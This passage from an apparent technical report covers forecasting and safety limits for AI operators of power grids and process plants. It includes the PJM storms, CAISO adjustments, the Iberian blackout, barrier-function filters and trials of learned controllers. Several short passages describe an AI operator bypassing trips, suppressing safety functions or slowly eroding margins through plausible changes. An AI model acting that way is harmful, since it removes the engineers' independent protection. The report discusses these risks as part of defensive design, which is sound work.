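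Plant failures were a bigger problem than the load forecast. By 8 a.m. on the 24th, about 46,000 MW, or 24%, of PJM's capacity had failed. Nearly 33,000 MW of this had failed in the previous 24 hours, three times the error in the load forecast. PJM had planned around the availability and start-up times that plant owners reported, but 92% of the failures came with less than an hour's notice or none. Only 37 of 578 gas-fired units had reported that they would need longer notice than usual. PJM's software received these reports as data, but an idle plant's reported availability is a forecast until someone tries to start it.

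The shortage showed up at once as low ACE. Over the two days PJM called on its synchronised reserve five times, four of them in response to low ACE. This reserve is spare output from running plants and quick cuts in demand that should be available within ten minutes. All five calls lasted more than ten minutes, compared with 36% of PJM's calls since the start of 2021. PJM also cut its exports by more than 45,000 megawatt-hours on the 24th and paid customers to use less electricity, and it did not have to disconnect anyone.

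Some of PJM's neighbours in the south-eastern United States, including the Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy, disconnected more than 5,400 MW of demand in total, at different times. FERC and NERC call this the largest controlled disconnection in the history of the eastern grid. The loss of imports from PJM made the utilities' shortages worse, but they had also lost many of their own plants.

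The emergency measures also lowered the meter reading later used to judge the forecast. The metered load on the morning of the 24th was only 128,541 MW because customers had cut their use by about 2,500 MW. The 5:45 a.m. forecast was 0.5% above the metered load but 1.4% below what the load would have been without the cuts. A model retrained on the metered figure would underestimate demand on the next very cold morning. The size of the cut is uncertain, since PJM first estimated 7,400 MW and later about 3,500 MW for the two days together.

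### January 2026: a forecast that was too high

By January 2026 PJM had begun to commit plants days ahead when a storm threatened their fuel supply. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) describes how PJM did this for Winter Storm Fern. On Thursday 22 January it forecast a load of about 147,300 MW for 8 a.m. on Tuesday the 27th. The winter record, set a year earlier, was 143,900 MW. After allowing for wind, PJM expected Tuesday to be 2°F colder than the record day, and expected the extra cold to add about 2,000 MW. It added another 2,000 MW for a year's growth in demand. The estimate was sensible given the weather forecast.

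PJM had to act on the forecast early because of the gas market. By 9 a.m. on Friday, it had to choose which gas plants would run from Saturday morning to 10 a.m. on Tuesday, two hours after the forecast peak. Pipeline operators required many plants to take gas at a steady rate, and the plants had to buy it for the whole period, so some told PJM that they could not run for less than 72 hours.

Tuesday was 6°F warmer than predicted, and the load peaked at about 136,400 MW. Schools and offices had also closed because of the snow. Schools usually announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., after PJM's 1 p.m. deadline for publishing the next day's forecast.

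At 6 p.m. on Monday the forecast for Tuesday's peak was still 147,242 MW, almost unchanged after four days. It was about 10,800 MW too high, an error nearly as large as the one on the evening of 23 December 2022, when the forecast was too low. Monday's load peaked at 134,000 MW, about 3,800 MW below its forecast. The bias correction that would have worked so well in 2022 would have lowered Tuesday's forecast by the same amount, removing only about a third of the error and leaving the forecast 7,000 MW too high.

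Throughout the storm, buyers in the day-ahead market bid for less power than PJM forecast. Their bids for Tuesday's morning peak totaled 137,183 MW, within 1% of the actual load, but the bids were not consistently more accurate than PJM's forecast. On Friday the 30th, their bids for the morning were nearly 6,000 MW below the day's peak, while PJM's forecast was about 3,000 MW above it.

The five-minute dispatch could reduce the output of running plants to match the lower load, but it could not cancel their commitments or return their gas. Many plants ran at a loss, and PJM covered the losses with payments called uplift, which came to $203 million for Tuesday alone. Uplift for the ten days from 24 January totaled $805 million, according to *Winter Storm Fern*, a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor (Romero Luna, 2026). The forecast error doesn't explain all of this cost, because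 PJM also committed plants early in case fuel was unavailable or plants failed to start.

That protection may have worked. Fuel-related failures peaked at about 1,600 MW, compared with 9,500 MW in December 2022, and Romero Luna credits PJM's more cautious approach since then. But PJM also reports that gas production in the north-east fell by about 5%, compared with 30% in 2022, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

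Whether $805 million was too much depends on what it prevented. FERC and NERC cite an estimate that the Texas blackout of February 2021 cost $80 billion to $130 billion. Assuming a failure in PJM would cost $80 billion, the uplift was worth paying if it lowered the chance of one by at least a percentage point. Preventing a repeat of December 2022, when PJM kept all its customers connected, would justify much less.

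Grid operators therefore have a reason to prefer forecasts that are slightly high. Travis Kavulla, an executive at the power company NRG Energy, told S&P Global that operators typically overestimate demand. If too many plants are running, operators can use live readings to correct the surplus within minutes, at a financial cost. The readings show a shortage just as quickly, but operators still lack the plants they need to cover it.

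### California's manual adjustments

Grid operators can also change a forecast by hand. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, schedules power in hour-ahead, 15-minute and five-minute markets, and its staff can raise or lower the load forecast in each. According to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), they do this to correct for inaccuracies in the models and to hold back plants that can raise their output quickly.

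The largest regular adjustments come in the evening, when solar output drops and demand is high. Between 6 and 7 p.m. in 2025, staff added an average of about 1,400 MW to the 15-minute forecast but 430 MW to the five-minute one. For comparison, the highest load of the year was 44,506 MW. The evening additions were about 400 MW smaller than the largest ones in 2023 and 2024, but the largest average morning addition rose from about 70 MW to 770 MW. Some individual adjustments exceeded 2,500 MW, for example in mid-March, when solar output was unusually low.

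The market monitor calls CAISO an outlier among the western grids that share its real-time market for the size and frequency of these adjustments in the 15-minute market. It says the adjustments help push evening prices there above those in the five-minute market, although Kurlinski (2026) describes the difference as slight in *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance*, the monitor's slides on the same report.

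If staff expected the load to be 1,400 MW above the forecast, they would presumably add about as much to the five-minute forecast. The gap of nearly 1,000 MW suggests that much of the evening adjustment is a reserve that they enter as load. This may be prudent, but an AI operator that received only the adjusted figure would find the 15-minute forecast too high every evening, and a bias correction would then remove the reserve that staff had added on purpose. Recording the forecast and the adjustment separately would prevent this.

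### Reserves sized to the uncertainty

Grid operators have traditionally sized part of their reserve to cover the loss of their largest plant or line, regardless of how accurate the load forecast is. They size a newer kind of reserve by how wrong the forecast could be. It usually covers errors in forecast net load (demand minus wind and solar output), because errors in any of the three affect how much the other plants must produce.

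The grid operator chooses a percentile of the likely forecast errors and buys enough reserve to cover it. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 1,000 MW, covering the 75th percentile takes about 670 MW, the 90th about 1,280 and the 97.5th about 1,960. Moving from the 90th to the 97.5th percentile therefore takes about 50% more reserve and reduces the share of hours in which demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve from 10% to 2.5%.

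In 2025 CAISO chose this level day by day when it committed extra plants after the day-ahead market. It covered the 97.5th percentile on 4% of days, the 75th on 11% and the 50th on 33%, and made no adjustment on 52%. In May 2026 it introduced a reserve product that initially covers the 90th percentile, and it will consider covering the 97.5th in every hour. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring thinks the 97.5th could be far too much for most hours, because staff so rarely chose it. But staff were also adding up to 1,400 MW by hand in the evenings, so their day-ahead choices may understate how much reserve they wanted.

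Estimating the percentile is difficult too. CAISO uses a regression model to predict the uncertainty, using current forecasts of load, wind and solar. The model is used, for example, to test whether each area has enough capacity for the coming hour. Its range should contain 95% of the actual errors in this test, but in 2025 it contained between 88% and 92%, depending on the area. One reason is that the model predicts errors in forecasts made 45 to 55 minutes ahead, while the test also uses forecasts made up to 102.5 minutes ahead, which have larger errors. Kurlinski recommends a real-time reserve that covers uncertainty several hours ahead, when there is still time to start more plants.

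A reserve based only on errors in net load would have been too small in December 2022, when the cold raised demand and stopped plants at the same time. Suppose errors in the load forecast have a standard deviation of 3,000 MW and plant failures have one of 4,000 MW. If the two are independent, their combined standard deviation is 5,000 MW, the square root of the sum of the squares. If one storm drives both, it can be as high as 7,000 MW. At that level, covering the 97.5th percentile takes a reserve of about 13,700 MW instead of 9,800 MW.

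The reserve also has to deliver when the grid operator calls on it. Smith and Kimmel report that PJM expected 2,067 MW by the end of a nine-minute call on 18 January 2026 but received 1,101 MW. In the other three calls that month, it received about as much as expected or slightly more. An AI operator should therefore measure the response to each call rather than assume that all the scheduled reserve will arrive.

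### Data centres and the load forecast

Load forecasts work well partly because most customers are small. A million homes might each use 2 kilowatts on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt. If their variations are independent, total demand averages 2,000 MW with a standard deviation of only 1 MW. Weather changes demand in all the homes at once, but a model can learn this effect from years of records.

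Five data centres of 400 MW each use the same total. If one of them stops a large computing job or switches to its own generators, the load falls by up to 400 MW, and operators can't predict the drop from the temperature or the time of day. Several can also switch at once if they react to the same disturbance. According to NERC, a transmission line fault in July 2024 led data centres in the eastern United States to drop about 1,500 MW of load from the grid.

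A filter with an outlier gate might reject such a sudden drop as a meter fault. Grid frequency provides an independent check, because a real loss of 1,500 MW of load speeds up the generators. On the grid in the earlier example, the frequency would rise by about 0.02 hertz in the first second. If the meter shows the drop but the frequency doesn't change, the meter is probably wrong. Frequency can't show when the data centres will reconnect, though, so the forecast for the next few hours remains uncertain.

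New data centres also cause model drift. A model that learned last year how load depends on temperature will forecast too low by the amount of load connected since. Staff can adjust for this sooner with a schedule of new connections than with a bias correction. PJM made a similar adjustment when it added 2,000 MW to its January forecast to account for general growth.

The average percentage error could fall while the worst errors grow. If 10,000 MW of steady data-centre load joins a grid of 120,000 MW and the usual error stays at 2,100 MW, the error falls from 1.75% to 1.6%. But on a day when much of that new load disconnects, the forecast could be wrong by thousands of megawatts.

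Data-centre owners could reduce this uncertainty by sharing live meter readings, which would help with forecasts for the next few minutes, and planned changes in use, which would help with forecasts for the next day. Like the gas plants' reports in 2022, the plans would be reliable only if the owners kept them up to date.

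## Engineering limits that a forecast may not override

To protect equipment from a controller's mistakes, engineers use devices that the controller cannot command. Each device compares a measured quantity with a fixed limit and acts when the quantity crosses that limit, whatever the controller predicts.

### Protection with its own sensors

The simplest example is a relief valve. A spring holds it shut until the pressure in the vessel is high enough to push it open and let gas or liquid out. A protective relay guards electrical equipment by measuring current or voltage and opening a circuit breaker, often within a tenth of a second. An interlock can be as simple as a switch that keeps a pump from starting while its outlet is shut. For hazards that need more logic, plants use a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensor, small computer, and valve or breaker. In the ten-metre tank,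 this system could be a float switch at 9.5 metres that cuts power to the pump.

Using a separate sensor for the shutdown makes overflows much rarer. Suppose the tank's controller lets the level run too high once a year, one time in ten because its level sensor reads too low. If an independent float switch fails one time in 200, the tank overflows about once in 200 years. If the shutdown logic uses the controller's own sensor, it fails whenever that sensor reads too low, and the tank overflows about once in ten years.

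Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, applies the same reasoning to AI operators. Process safety engineers assume that every controller will eventually be wrong, so no controller should be its own last line of protection. An AI operator may optimise and advise, but it should be unable to change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass a shutdown. Foster (2026), in *The Overlooked Industrial AI Race*, also recommends keeping AI out of certified control loops altogether. Both are opinion pieces based on long engineering practice, and neither includes data on accidents with AI operators.

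Separate hardware can still fail. The gas regulators in the Merrimack Valley accident were mechanical and working properly, but their sensing lines were attached to the wrong pipe.

### Safety integrity levels

The international standard IEC 61508 grades protective functions by their probability of failure on demand, which is the average chance that a function does not act when it is needed.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands missed, at worst |
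|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |

The grade belongs to the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve or breaker, so an excellent computer cannot make up for a poor valve. It also depends on testing, because a broken float switch gives no sign of its condition until someone tests it or the tank overflows. For a single device with a rate λ of hidden dangerous failures and a time T between tests, the probability is roughly

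probability of failure on demand = λ × T / 2

A switch that has one hidden failure per hundred years and is tested every year has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.005, which is SIL 2. If it is tested every five years, the probability rises to 0.025, which is only SIL 1.

These probabilities apply to functions with no more than one demand a year. An AI operator can break that condition without altering the protection. If it learns to fill the tank as fast as possible and let the float switch stop the pump, the switch might have to act ten times a year. At a failure probability of 0.005, the tank would then overflow about once in 20 years instead of once in 200. For functions with more frequent demands, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour.

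A safety integrity level (SIL) describes only a safety function's failures to act when needed. A SIL 3 function may still trip needlessly every month, so designers have to limit needless trips separately, for example with sensor voting.

### Limits in software

Engineers also put software between a learned controller and the equipment to keep the process away from its trip points. The simplest method is action clipping, which limits each command to a fixed range or rate of change. Foster recommends both limits, along with safe states that the model cannot override.

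Clipping applies the same limit whatever the state of the process. Suppose a narrower tank, also ten metres tall, has a pump that can raise the level by 0.6 metres a minute. That rate is harmless at three metres but dangerous at 9.9. A fixed cap of 0.25 metres a minute would increase the time to fill the tank from three metres to nine from 10 minutes to 24, and the tank could still overflow if the pump kept running. Koelemij describes a related weakness, in which a compromised AI system makes a series of small, plausible changes that together use up the plant's margin.

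A control barrier function ties the permitted action to the remaining margin. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge. The rule is that h may not shrink faster than a fixed proportion of its current value:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

For the narrow tank, h is the distance between the limit and the highest level that the reading allows. The limit is 10 metres, the reading is 9.2, the sensor may be wrong by up to 0.3, and α is 0.5 per minute. If nothing flows out and the pump responds at once, the calculation is:

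- highest possible level: 9.2 + 0.3 = 9.5 metres
- remaining margin: 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 metres
- permitted rise: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 metres a minute

The safety filter then picks the permitted action closest to the request. A request for 0.2 metres a minute passes unchanged, and a request for 0.6 becomes 0.25. Without the filter, a level of 9.5 metres would reach the top in 50 seconds. With it, the margin shrinks to 0.30 metres after one minute, 0.18 after two and 0.04 after five, but never reaches zero. The filter leaves some capacity unused, because the tank never fills beyond 9.7 metres if the sensor is accurate.

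The filter's result depends on which level it uses. If it used the model's forecast of 5.0 metres with the same allowance, the margin would be 4.7 metres, and the filter would pass the request for 0.6 unchanged. A cautious design uses the higher of the forecast and the reading, so the forecast can tighten the restriction but never relax it. However, a forecast that is wrongly high will slow the pump unnecessarily.

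This simple barrier function uses only the present margin, so it acts too late if the equipment responds slowly. A predictive safety filter simulates what would happen next and accepts an action only if a backup plan could still bring the process to a safe state afterwards, within all the limits. Suppose the pump is off, starts instantly, and takes a minute to run down evenly after it is switched off. The filter recalculates every half minute. Running at 0.6 metres a minute for half a minute would add 0.3 metres, and the run-down would add another 0.3, raising the level from 9.5 to 10.1. The filter therefore cuts the request to 0.5 metres a minute, which would bring the level to exactly 10.0 if the pump were switched off after that half minute. If the software cannot find an acceptable plan in time, it carries out the next step of the last acceptable one.

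The Simplex design, from the 1990s, combines a learned controller, a simple fallback controller, and a switch that hands control to the fallback while the fallback can still recover. In the tank, the fallback might turn the pump off above a set level. Because the switch doesn't inspect or change individual actions, it has to allow for the worst possible action before the next check. With the same pump, half-minute checks and sensor, it must act at a reading of 10 − 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3, or 9.1 metres, so at 9.2 the fallback would already be in control. The design also needs a lower level for handing control back, perhaps 8.5 metres, or the two controllers would alternate every half minute.

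### What the guarantees assume

All these methods can come with mathematical proofs that the process stays within its limits. The proofs hold only while the sensors, the timing, the model and the actuators behave as the designer assumed.

The barrier function in the example allows for a sensor error of 0.3 metres. If the sensor reads 0.8 metres low, the tank is already full at a reading of 9.2, and the filter still lets the pump add 0.25 metres a minute. The allowance may be three times the sensor's usual error, which covers random noise but not a displaced or drifting sensor. At Taum Sauk the sensors read about four feet low, so a filter using them would have needed an allowance of at least four feet to prevent the overflow. If a sensor reads too high, the filter holds the pump back while the tank runs dry.

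The process keeps moving between calculations. If the filter limits the rise to 0.25 metres a minute and recalculates within two minutes, the 0.5-metre margin is enough. If it recalculates every three minutes, the level can rise by 0.75 metres and overflow the tank. Old data cause a similar error. When the level is rising at 0.6 metres a minute, a one-minute-old reading can be 0.6 metres too low, which is twice the allowance.

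The model can also be wrong about the flows. Suppose a unit downstream normally draws 0.3 metres a minute, so the filter lets the pump supply 0.3 more than the permitted rise. If the outlet then jams shut, the filter slows the pump as the level rises but still allows the extra 0.3. It would not stop the pump until the reading reached 10.3 metres, and the tank is only ten metres tall. Having the filter assume no outflow when the level is near the top avoids this, but the tank has to run slightly lower.

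Finally, the actuator may not carry out the command. If the pump's breaker sticks, even a perfect calculation has no effect. In other cases no command is enough, such as when a second pipe that the controller can't close is filling the tank.

A safety filter that uses the controller's sensor and breaker therefore cannot replace the float switch. It can reduce how often the switch has to act, which makes an overflow less likely if the switch keeps its own sensor and its own way of cutting the power.

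### When a trip makes things worse

Fixed limits can also cause harm. A needless shutdown of a refinery unit can lose days of production, and restarting the unit is hazardous, as in the Texas City explosion, which happened during a startup. On a power grid, a trip that protects one plant can endanger others.

The owner of a plant may have little reason to consider that danger. Suppose that staying connected through a high voltage carries a one-in-1,000 chance of €20 million in damage, while tripping loses €2,000 in sales. Staying connected has an expected cost of €20,000, so the owner will prefer to let the plant trip. But if the trip also carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a blackout that costs €1 billion, it imposes an expected cost of €100,000 on everyone else. The plant should stay connected under the rule for unequal costs. Grid codes therefore require plants to ride through disturbances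 up to a stated voltage and duration.

Such trips helped cause the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel of 49 regulators and grid specialists, which published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in continental Europe to result from rising voltage and cascading disconnections.

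Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the network and the equipment on it without delivering energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Power plants and large coils called shunt reactors can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so when one cut its output or tripped, it absorbed less and the voltage rose.

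Two episodes of oscillation had disturbed the grid between 12:03 and 12:22. Operators damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. They had also switched off some shunt reactors while the voltage was low. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides on the findings, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in service at 12:32. Staff had to switch the rest on by hand and ran out of time.

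There was also little margin between normal operating voltages and those at which plants could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) network to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in most of Europe. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The network's permitted maximum could therefore be the point at which some plants were allowed to disconnect.

### Which disconnections were correct

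*Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the grid operator Red Eléctrica, assesses each disconnection. The company has an interest in the outcome because it was responsible for the voltage on the transmission network. The table gives the report's findings for some of the disconnections.

| Time | What disconnected | Evidence on voltage | Red Eléctrica's finding |
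|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Transformer in Granada, carrying 355 MW | Below 418 kV on the 400 kV side | Incorrect |
| 12:33:16 | Plants at one Badajoz substation, 582 MW | Within limits on slow readings, with no high-speed record | Incorrect, at least in part |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plant at another Badajoz substation, 145 MW | Within limits, judging from a nearby substation | Incorrect |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in Segovia and Huelva, 57 MW | None at the connection point | Undetermined |
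| 12:33:17 | Solar generation in Seville, 550 MW | Trip began at the generators' end of the line | Incorrect |
| 12:33:17 | Solar plant in Cáceres, 37.5 MW | Below the level it had to withstand for an hour, by its owner's data | Incorrect |
| 12:33:19 | 220 kV line from Arganda to Loeches | An instrument misread the voltage on one phase | Caused by a measurement error |
| 12:33:23 | 400 kV line from Valdecaballeros to Maguilla | Above 480 kV | Correct |

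"Incorrect" here means that the plant disconnected when the rules required it to stay connected. The relay may still have worked exactly as its owner had set it. The panel found overvoltage thresholds set below the required levels, and Power Magazine adds that some relays were wrongly set to trip instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Only the Arganda–Loeches line in the table is a clear case of a false reading.

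The number of improper trips is uncertain. The trade publication Digital Substation reports at least ten from the final report, while Red Eléctrica (2026) counts at least nine in the same document. Other trips have no known cause. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* quotes the panel's explanation that some plant owners had no fault records to provide. The voltage at Badajoz is also uncertain. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives 435.4 kV from the panel's earlier report, with a caveat about the measurement. That figure would put the network just above its limit instead of within it.

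### Two true readings of different voltages

At Granada, the plant's relay detected an overvoltage while the network was within its limits. Both measurements can be right because they come from different sides of a transformer. Many Spanish wind and solar plants feed a shared 220 kV substation, which a transformer connects to the 400 kV network. The rules apply at the 400 kV side, but the relay at Granada acted on the voltage at the 220 kV side.

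The ratio between the two sides is adjustable. A device called a tap changer alters it in steps to keep the plant's side steady. Suppose that during the earlier low voltages it had settled on a ratio that turned 390 kV into 230 kV. If the network then rose to 418 kV before the tap changer moved, the plant's side would reach

230 × 418 / 390 = 246.5 kV

That is above the 245 kV limit for the 220 kV network, although 418 kV is well below the 435 kV limit. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, considers a rapid rise like this the most likely cause of the first disconnections. It found rises of more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, while a tap changer typically waits 10 to 60 seconds before its first step. Two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, but Red Eléctrica also suspects slow tap changers.

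The Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. After it tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side rose from below 418 to 424 kV. Each later trip raised the voltage in the same way and brought other relays closer to their thresholds. Grid operators plan for the loss of any one large element, but this was a series of losses with a shared cause.

Small rooftop solar systems also tripped on high voltage. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) notes that this could happen while the transmission voltage was still acceptable. Operators could neither see nor control most of these systems.

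### Protection that worked as designed

Other protective systems met their requirements but failed to save the grid. As plants tripped, the frequency fell, and automatic schemes disconnected pumps and then customers to rebalance supply and demand. But disconnecting load raises the voltage, and EPRI thinks this may have made the overvoltage worse. Power Magazine reports the panel's conclusion that Spain's defences dealt mainly with falling frequency. By then, the voltage problem was causing the shortage of generation that lowered the frequency.

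Relays disconnected the alternating-current lines between Spain and France at 12:33:21, when the two grids had fallen out of step. The rest of Europe kept its power, apart from a brief disturbance in south-west France. Keeping the lines connected could have spread the collapse.

Operators had set a separate direct-current link to France at a constant 1,000 MW of exports to help damp the oscillations. The link had no frequency control, so it followed this fixed schedule regardless of the measured frequency and kept exporting while Spain was running out of power. The effect was the same as adding 1,000 MW of demand.

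The relay settings were only part of the cause. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Several conventional plants that should have controlled the voltage absorbed less than the rules required. Aelec, the association of Spanish utilities, blames Red Eléctrica for arranging too little voltage control, the Energy Institute reports. According to the panel's analysis, quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the inertia of more heavy spinning generators would not alone have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe.

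### Setting the limit beforehand

The blackout is good evidence that a badly chosen limit can do harm, but it does little to support letting a forecast override limits during an emergency. Red Eléctrica lists six disconnections, totalling 834 MW, within 650 milliseconds. Neither a control-room engineer nor a large language model could have reviewed them in that time. A faster program could have, but it would have needed the true voltage at each relay, and investigators still lack some of those readings.

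Engineers can instead correct the limit in advance. A relay's setting includes a threshold, a delay and a place of measurement, and each can be wrong. Suppose an owner sets the threshold at exactly 435 kV and the relay's instrument reads 1% high. The relay will then trip at a true voltage of 430.7 kV, inside the permitted range. Red Eléctrica recommends a delay and a threshold more than 2% above the required voltage, which for a 435 kV requirement means above 443.7 kV.

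The delay matters because equipment can usually survive a high voltage for a short time. Under a 2020 Spanish order, plants on the 400 kV network must withstand 440 kV for at least an hour and up to 480 kV momentarily. According to an extract from the final report, reposted on a blog as *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), the voltage was above 440 kV, or 1.1 times the nominal voltage, for 16 seconds. The one-hour requirement does not cover voltages above 440 kV, so whether a plant had to stay connected during those seconds depends on how high the voltage rose at its connection point and for how long. The panel recommends that grid operators check thresholds and minimum delays, and Enlit reports that the checks should include the transformers that serve groups of plants.

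Sometimes it is safer to have fewer automatic shutdowns, or trips. An emergency diesel generator at a nuclear plant normally trips to protect its engine from faults such as overheating. During a reactor emergency, the plant's safety logic bypasses most of those trips, because losing the power supply would be worse than losing the engine. Designers decide in advance when this bypass applies. An AI operator that could bypass the same trips whenever its forecast looked favourable would leave the engine unprotected when the forecast was wrong.

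An AI operator can still help by keeping the process far enough from its limits that trips are rare. It needs the relays' actual settings, and measurements from the same points the relays use. Just before the transformer at Granada tripped, a safety filter that checked only the 400 kV side would have found the voltage at least 17 kV below the 435 kV limit.

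## How learned controllers and language-model agents handle conflicting readings

An AI operator must use its readings well to keep a process away from its limits. Researchers have tested how learned controllers use readings in live plants, on laboratory hardware and in simulation. Sensors in a live plant drift and stick on their own, but nobody knows the exact true values. In a simulation, researchers know every true value, but the sensors are perfect unless someone programs a fault. Laboratory hardware has real sensors and delays, but the process is small and simple.

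### Reinforcement learning in working plants

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by scoring the results of its actions, for example by how much energy a plant uses. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live tests at two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One plant served a university campus and the other a building with shops, flats and a clinic. At each plant, the learned controller, BCOOLER, alternated days for three months with a rule-based controller from the equipment supplier Trane. After adjusting for weather and cooling demand, BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these tests as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

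The record for data centres is mixed. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) lists energy savings of 14% to 21% from reinforcement learning in a production data centre. It also lists two results from Google, which are a 40% cut in cooling energy that critics faulted for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, and a well-documented 17.9% cut in cost from predictive control. The economics survey does not count Google's cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, citing the lack of a known public primary source. However, Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

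Chemical plants have been slower to adopt reinforcement learning. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, give three reasons: it needs a lot of data, a controller trained on one system may not work on another, and designers have to choose the reward carefully. In 2022, Yokogawa reported that a reinforcement-learning controller had run a distillation process at a JSR chemical plant in Japan for 35 days. Yokogawa sells the technology, and the trial did not test how the controller handles false readings.

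BCOOLER is the best case for seeing what such a controller reads and what bounds it. Every five minutes it took in 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. It then generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed constraints. For each combination, a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements would reach. BCOOLER discarded a combination unless

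predicted value + α × spread ≤ limit

where the spread is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the chilled water must stay below 45°F, the average prediction is 44.6 and the spread is 0.3. With α at 2, the left side is 45.2, so BCOOLER discards the combination. From those that remained, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

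Conventional software also limited what BCOOLER could do. A set of rules determined how many chillers to run, and the building's management system checked each action and could change it before passing it to the equipment. BCOOLER kept measurements within their limits about as often as the rule-based controller did, though both sometimes failed to.

The networks' predictions tend to differ in situations they have rarely seen, so the spread between the predictions helps protect against errors there. It offers little protection against a false reading, because all the networks learned from the same thermometers. If one thermometer reads a degree low, the networks can agree closely on a prediction that is a degree too low.

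### When the sensors or the plant changed

When only one chiller in a plant is running, the thermometer at its outlet and the one in the shared pipe measure nearly the same water, so each can be used to check the other. Luo and colleagues compared these pairs and found that they often disagreed, and that the relationship between their readings changed abruptly when staff recalibrated the chillers' thermometers.

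BCOOLER learned to compensate for some of this miscalibration, but a learned correction can persist after the fault is fixed. If a thermometer reads 1°F too high and the networks have learned to correct for it, their temperature estimate will be 1°F too low once a technician fixes the thermometer. BCOOLER retrained every day, but a day adds only about 300 examples, compared with roughly 10,000 in a month. After a month with the faulty thermometer, a week of correct readings would make up only about a sixth of the data.

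A real change in equipment can shift readings as abruptly as a sensor recalibration. Dirt and mineral deposits slowly reduce a chiller's efficiency, and cleaning restores it at once. Forecasts from before the cleaning are then wrong and the new readings are right, whereas a recalibration changes the readings without any change in the water. A maintenance log would distinguish the two cases immediately, but BCOOLER's inputs were sensor measurements and equipment status.

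The team also found sensors that were stuck, jumped suddenly, gave physically impossible values or used different units from the constraints. They recalculated some values from other measurements and dropped others from the training data. During live control, automatic checks caught many such problems. If a measurement was missing from the current five-minute window, the software used an earlier value, provided the gap was short. The team found other faults only when they watched BCOOLER closely or noticed that the plant had dropped it from control.

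The trials were too short to compare versions of BCOOLER with and without these safeguards, and nobody fed it false readings on purpose. The energy savings show that it worked with ordinary, imperfect sensors, but not how it would respond to a serious false reading.

Early versions of the networks also predicted well but ignored the controller's own actions. The rule-based controller had hardly varied many of its settings, so the networks could predict its results from the measurements alone. Such forecasts cannot show what a different action would do. The team therefore tested whether predictions changed correctly when one setting changed, for instance when the chiller's target temperature moved by half a degree. They accepted a larger average error to pass these tests. They also trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the rule-based controller had produced about ten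 times as much.

### Three tests of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and using their results. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used one to set the power of two small heaters. Vyas, Gill and colleagues tested agents that help a plant recover from a fault. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, built GridDebugAgent, which looks for ways to fix problems in a power grid.

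| | Heater control (2025) | Fault recovery (June 2026) | Grid diagnosis (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Laboratory hardware and simulation | Simulation | Simulation |
| Task | Hold the average temperature of two heaters while a fan cools one | Keep a mixing unit and a chemical reactor working after a fault | Clear all voltage and overload problems in 39 scenarios on three test networks |
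| Compared with | A conventional PID controller | A second language model | The same kind of repair in one attempt, without a solver |
| Result | Average error 1.4 times PID's on hardware, 2.9 times in simulation | Mixing unit: 50 of 50 and 41 of 50 runs. Reactor: 28 of 30 and 23 of 30 | 17 of 39 repaired, compared with 3 of 39 |
| Time | Mean of 34 seconds per decision on hardware, 12 in simulation | 2 to 3 seconds per model call, 33 to 52 seconds per run | 13 tool calls per scenario on the smallest network, 42.5 on the largest |
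| False sensor? | No | Yes, but the agent was told about it | No |

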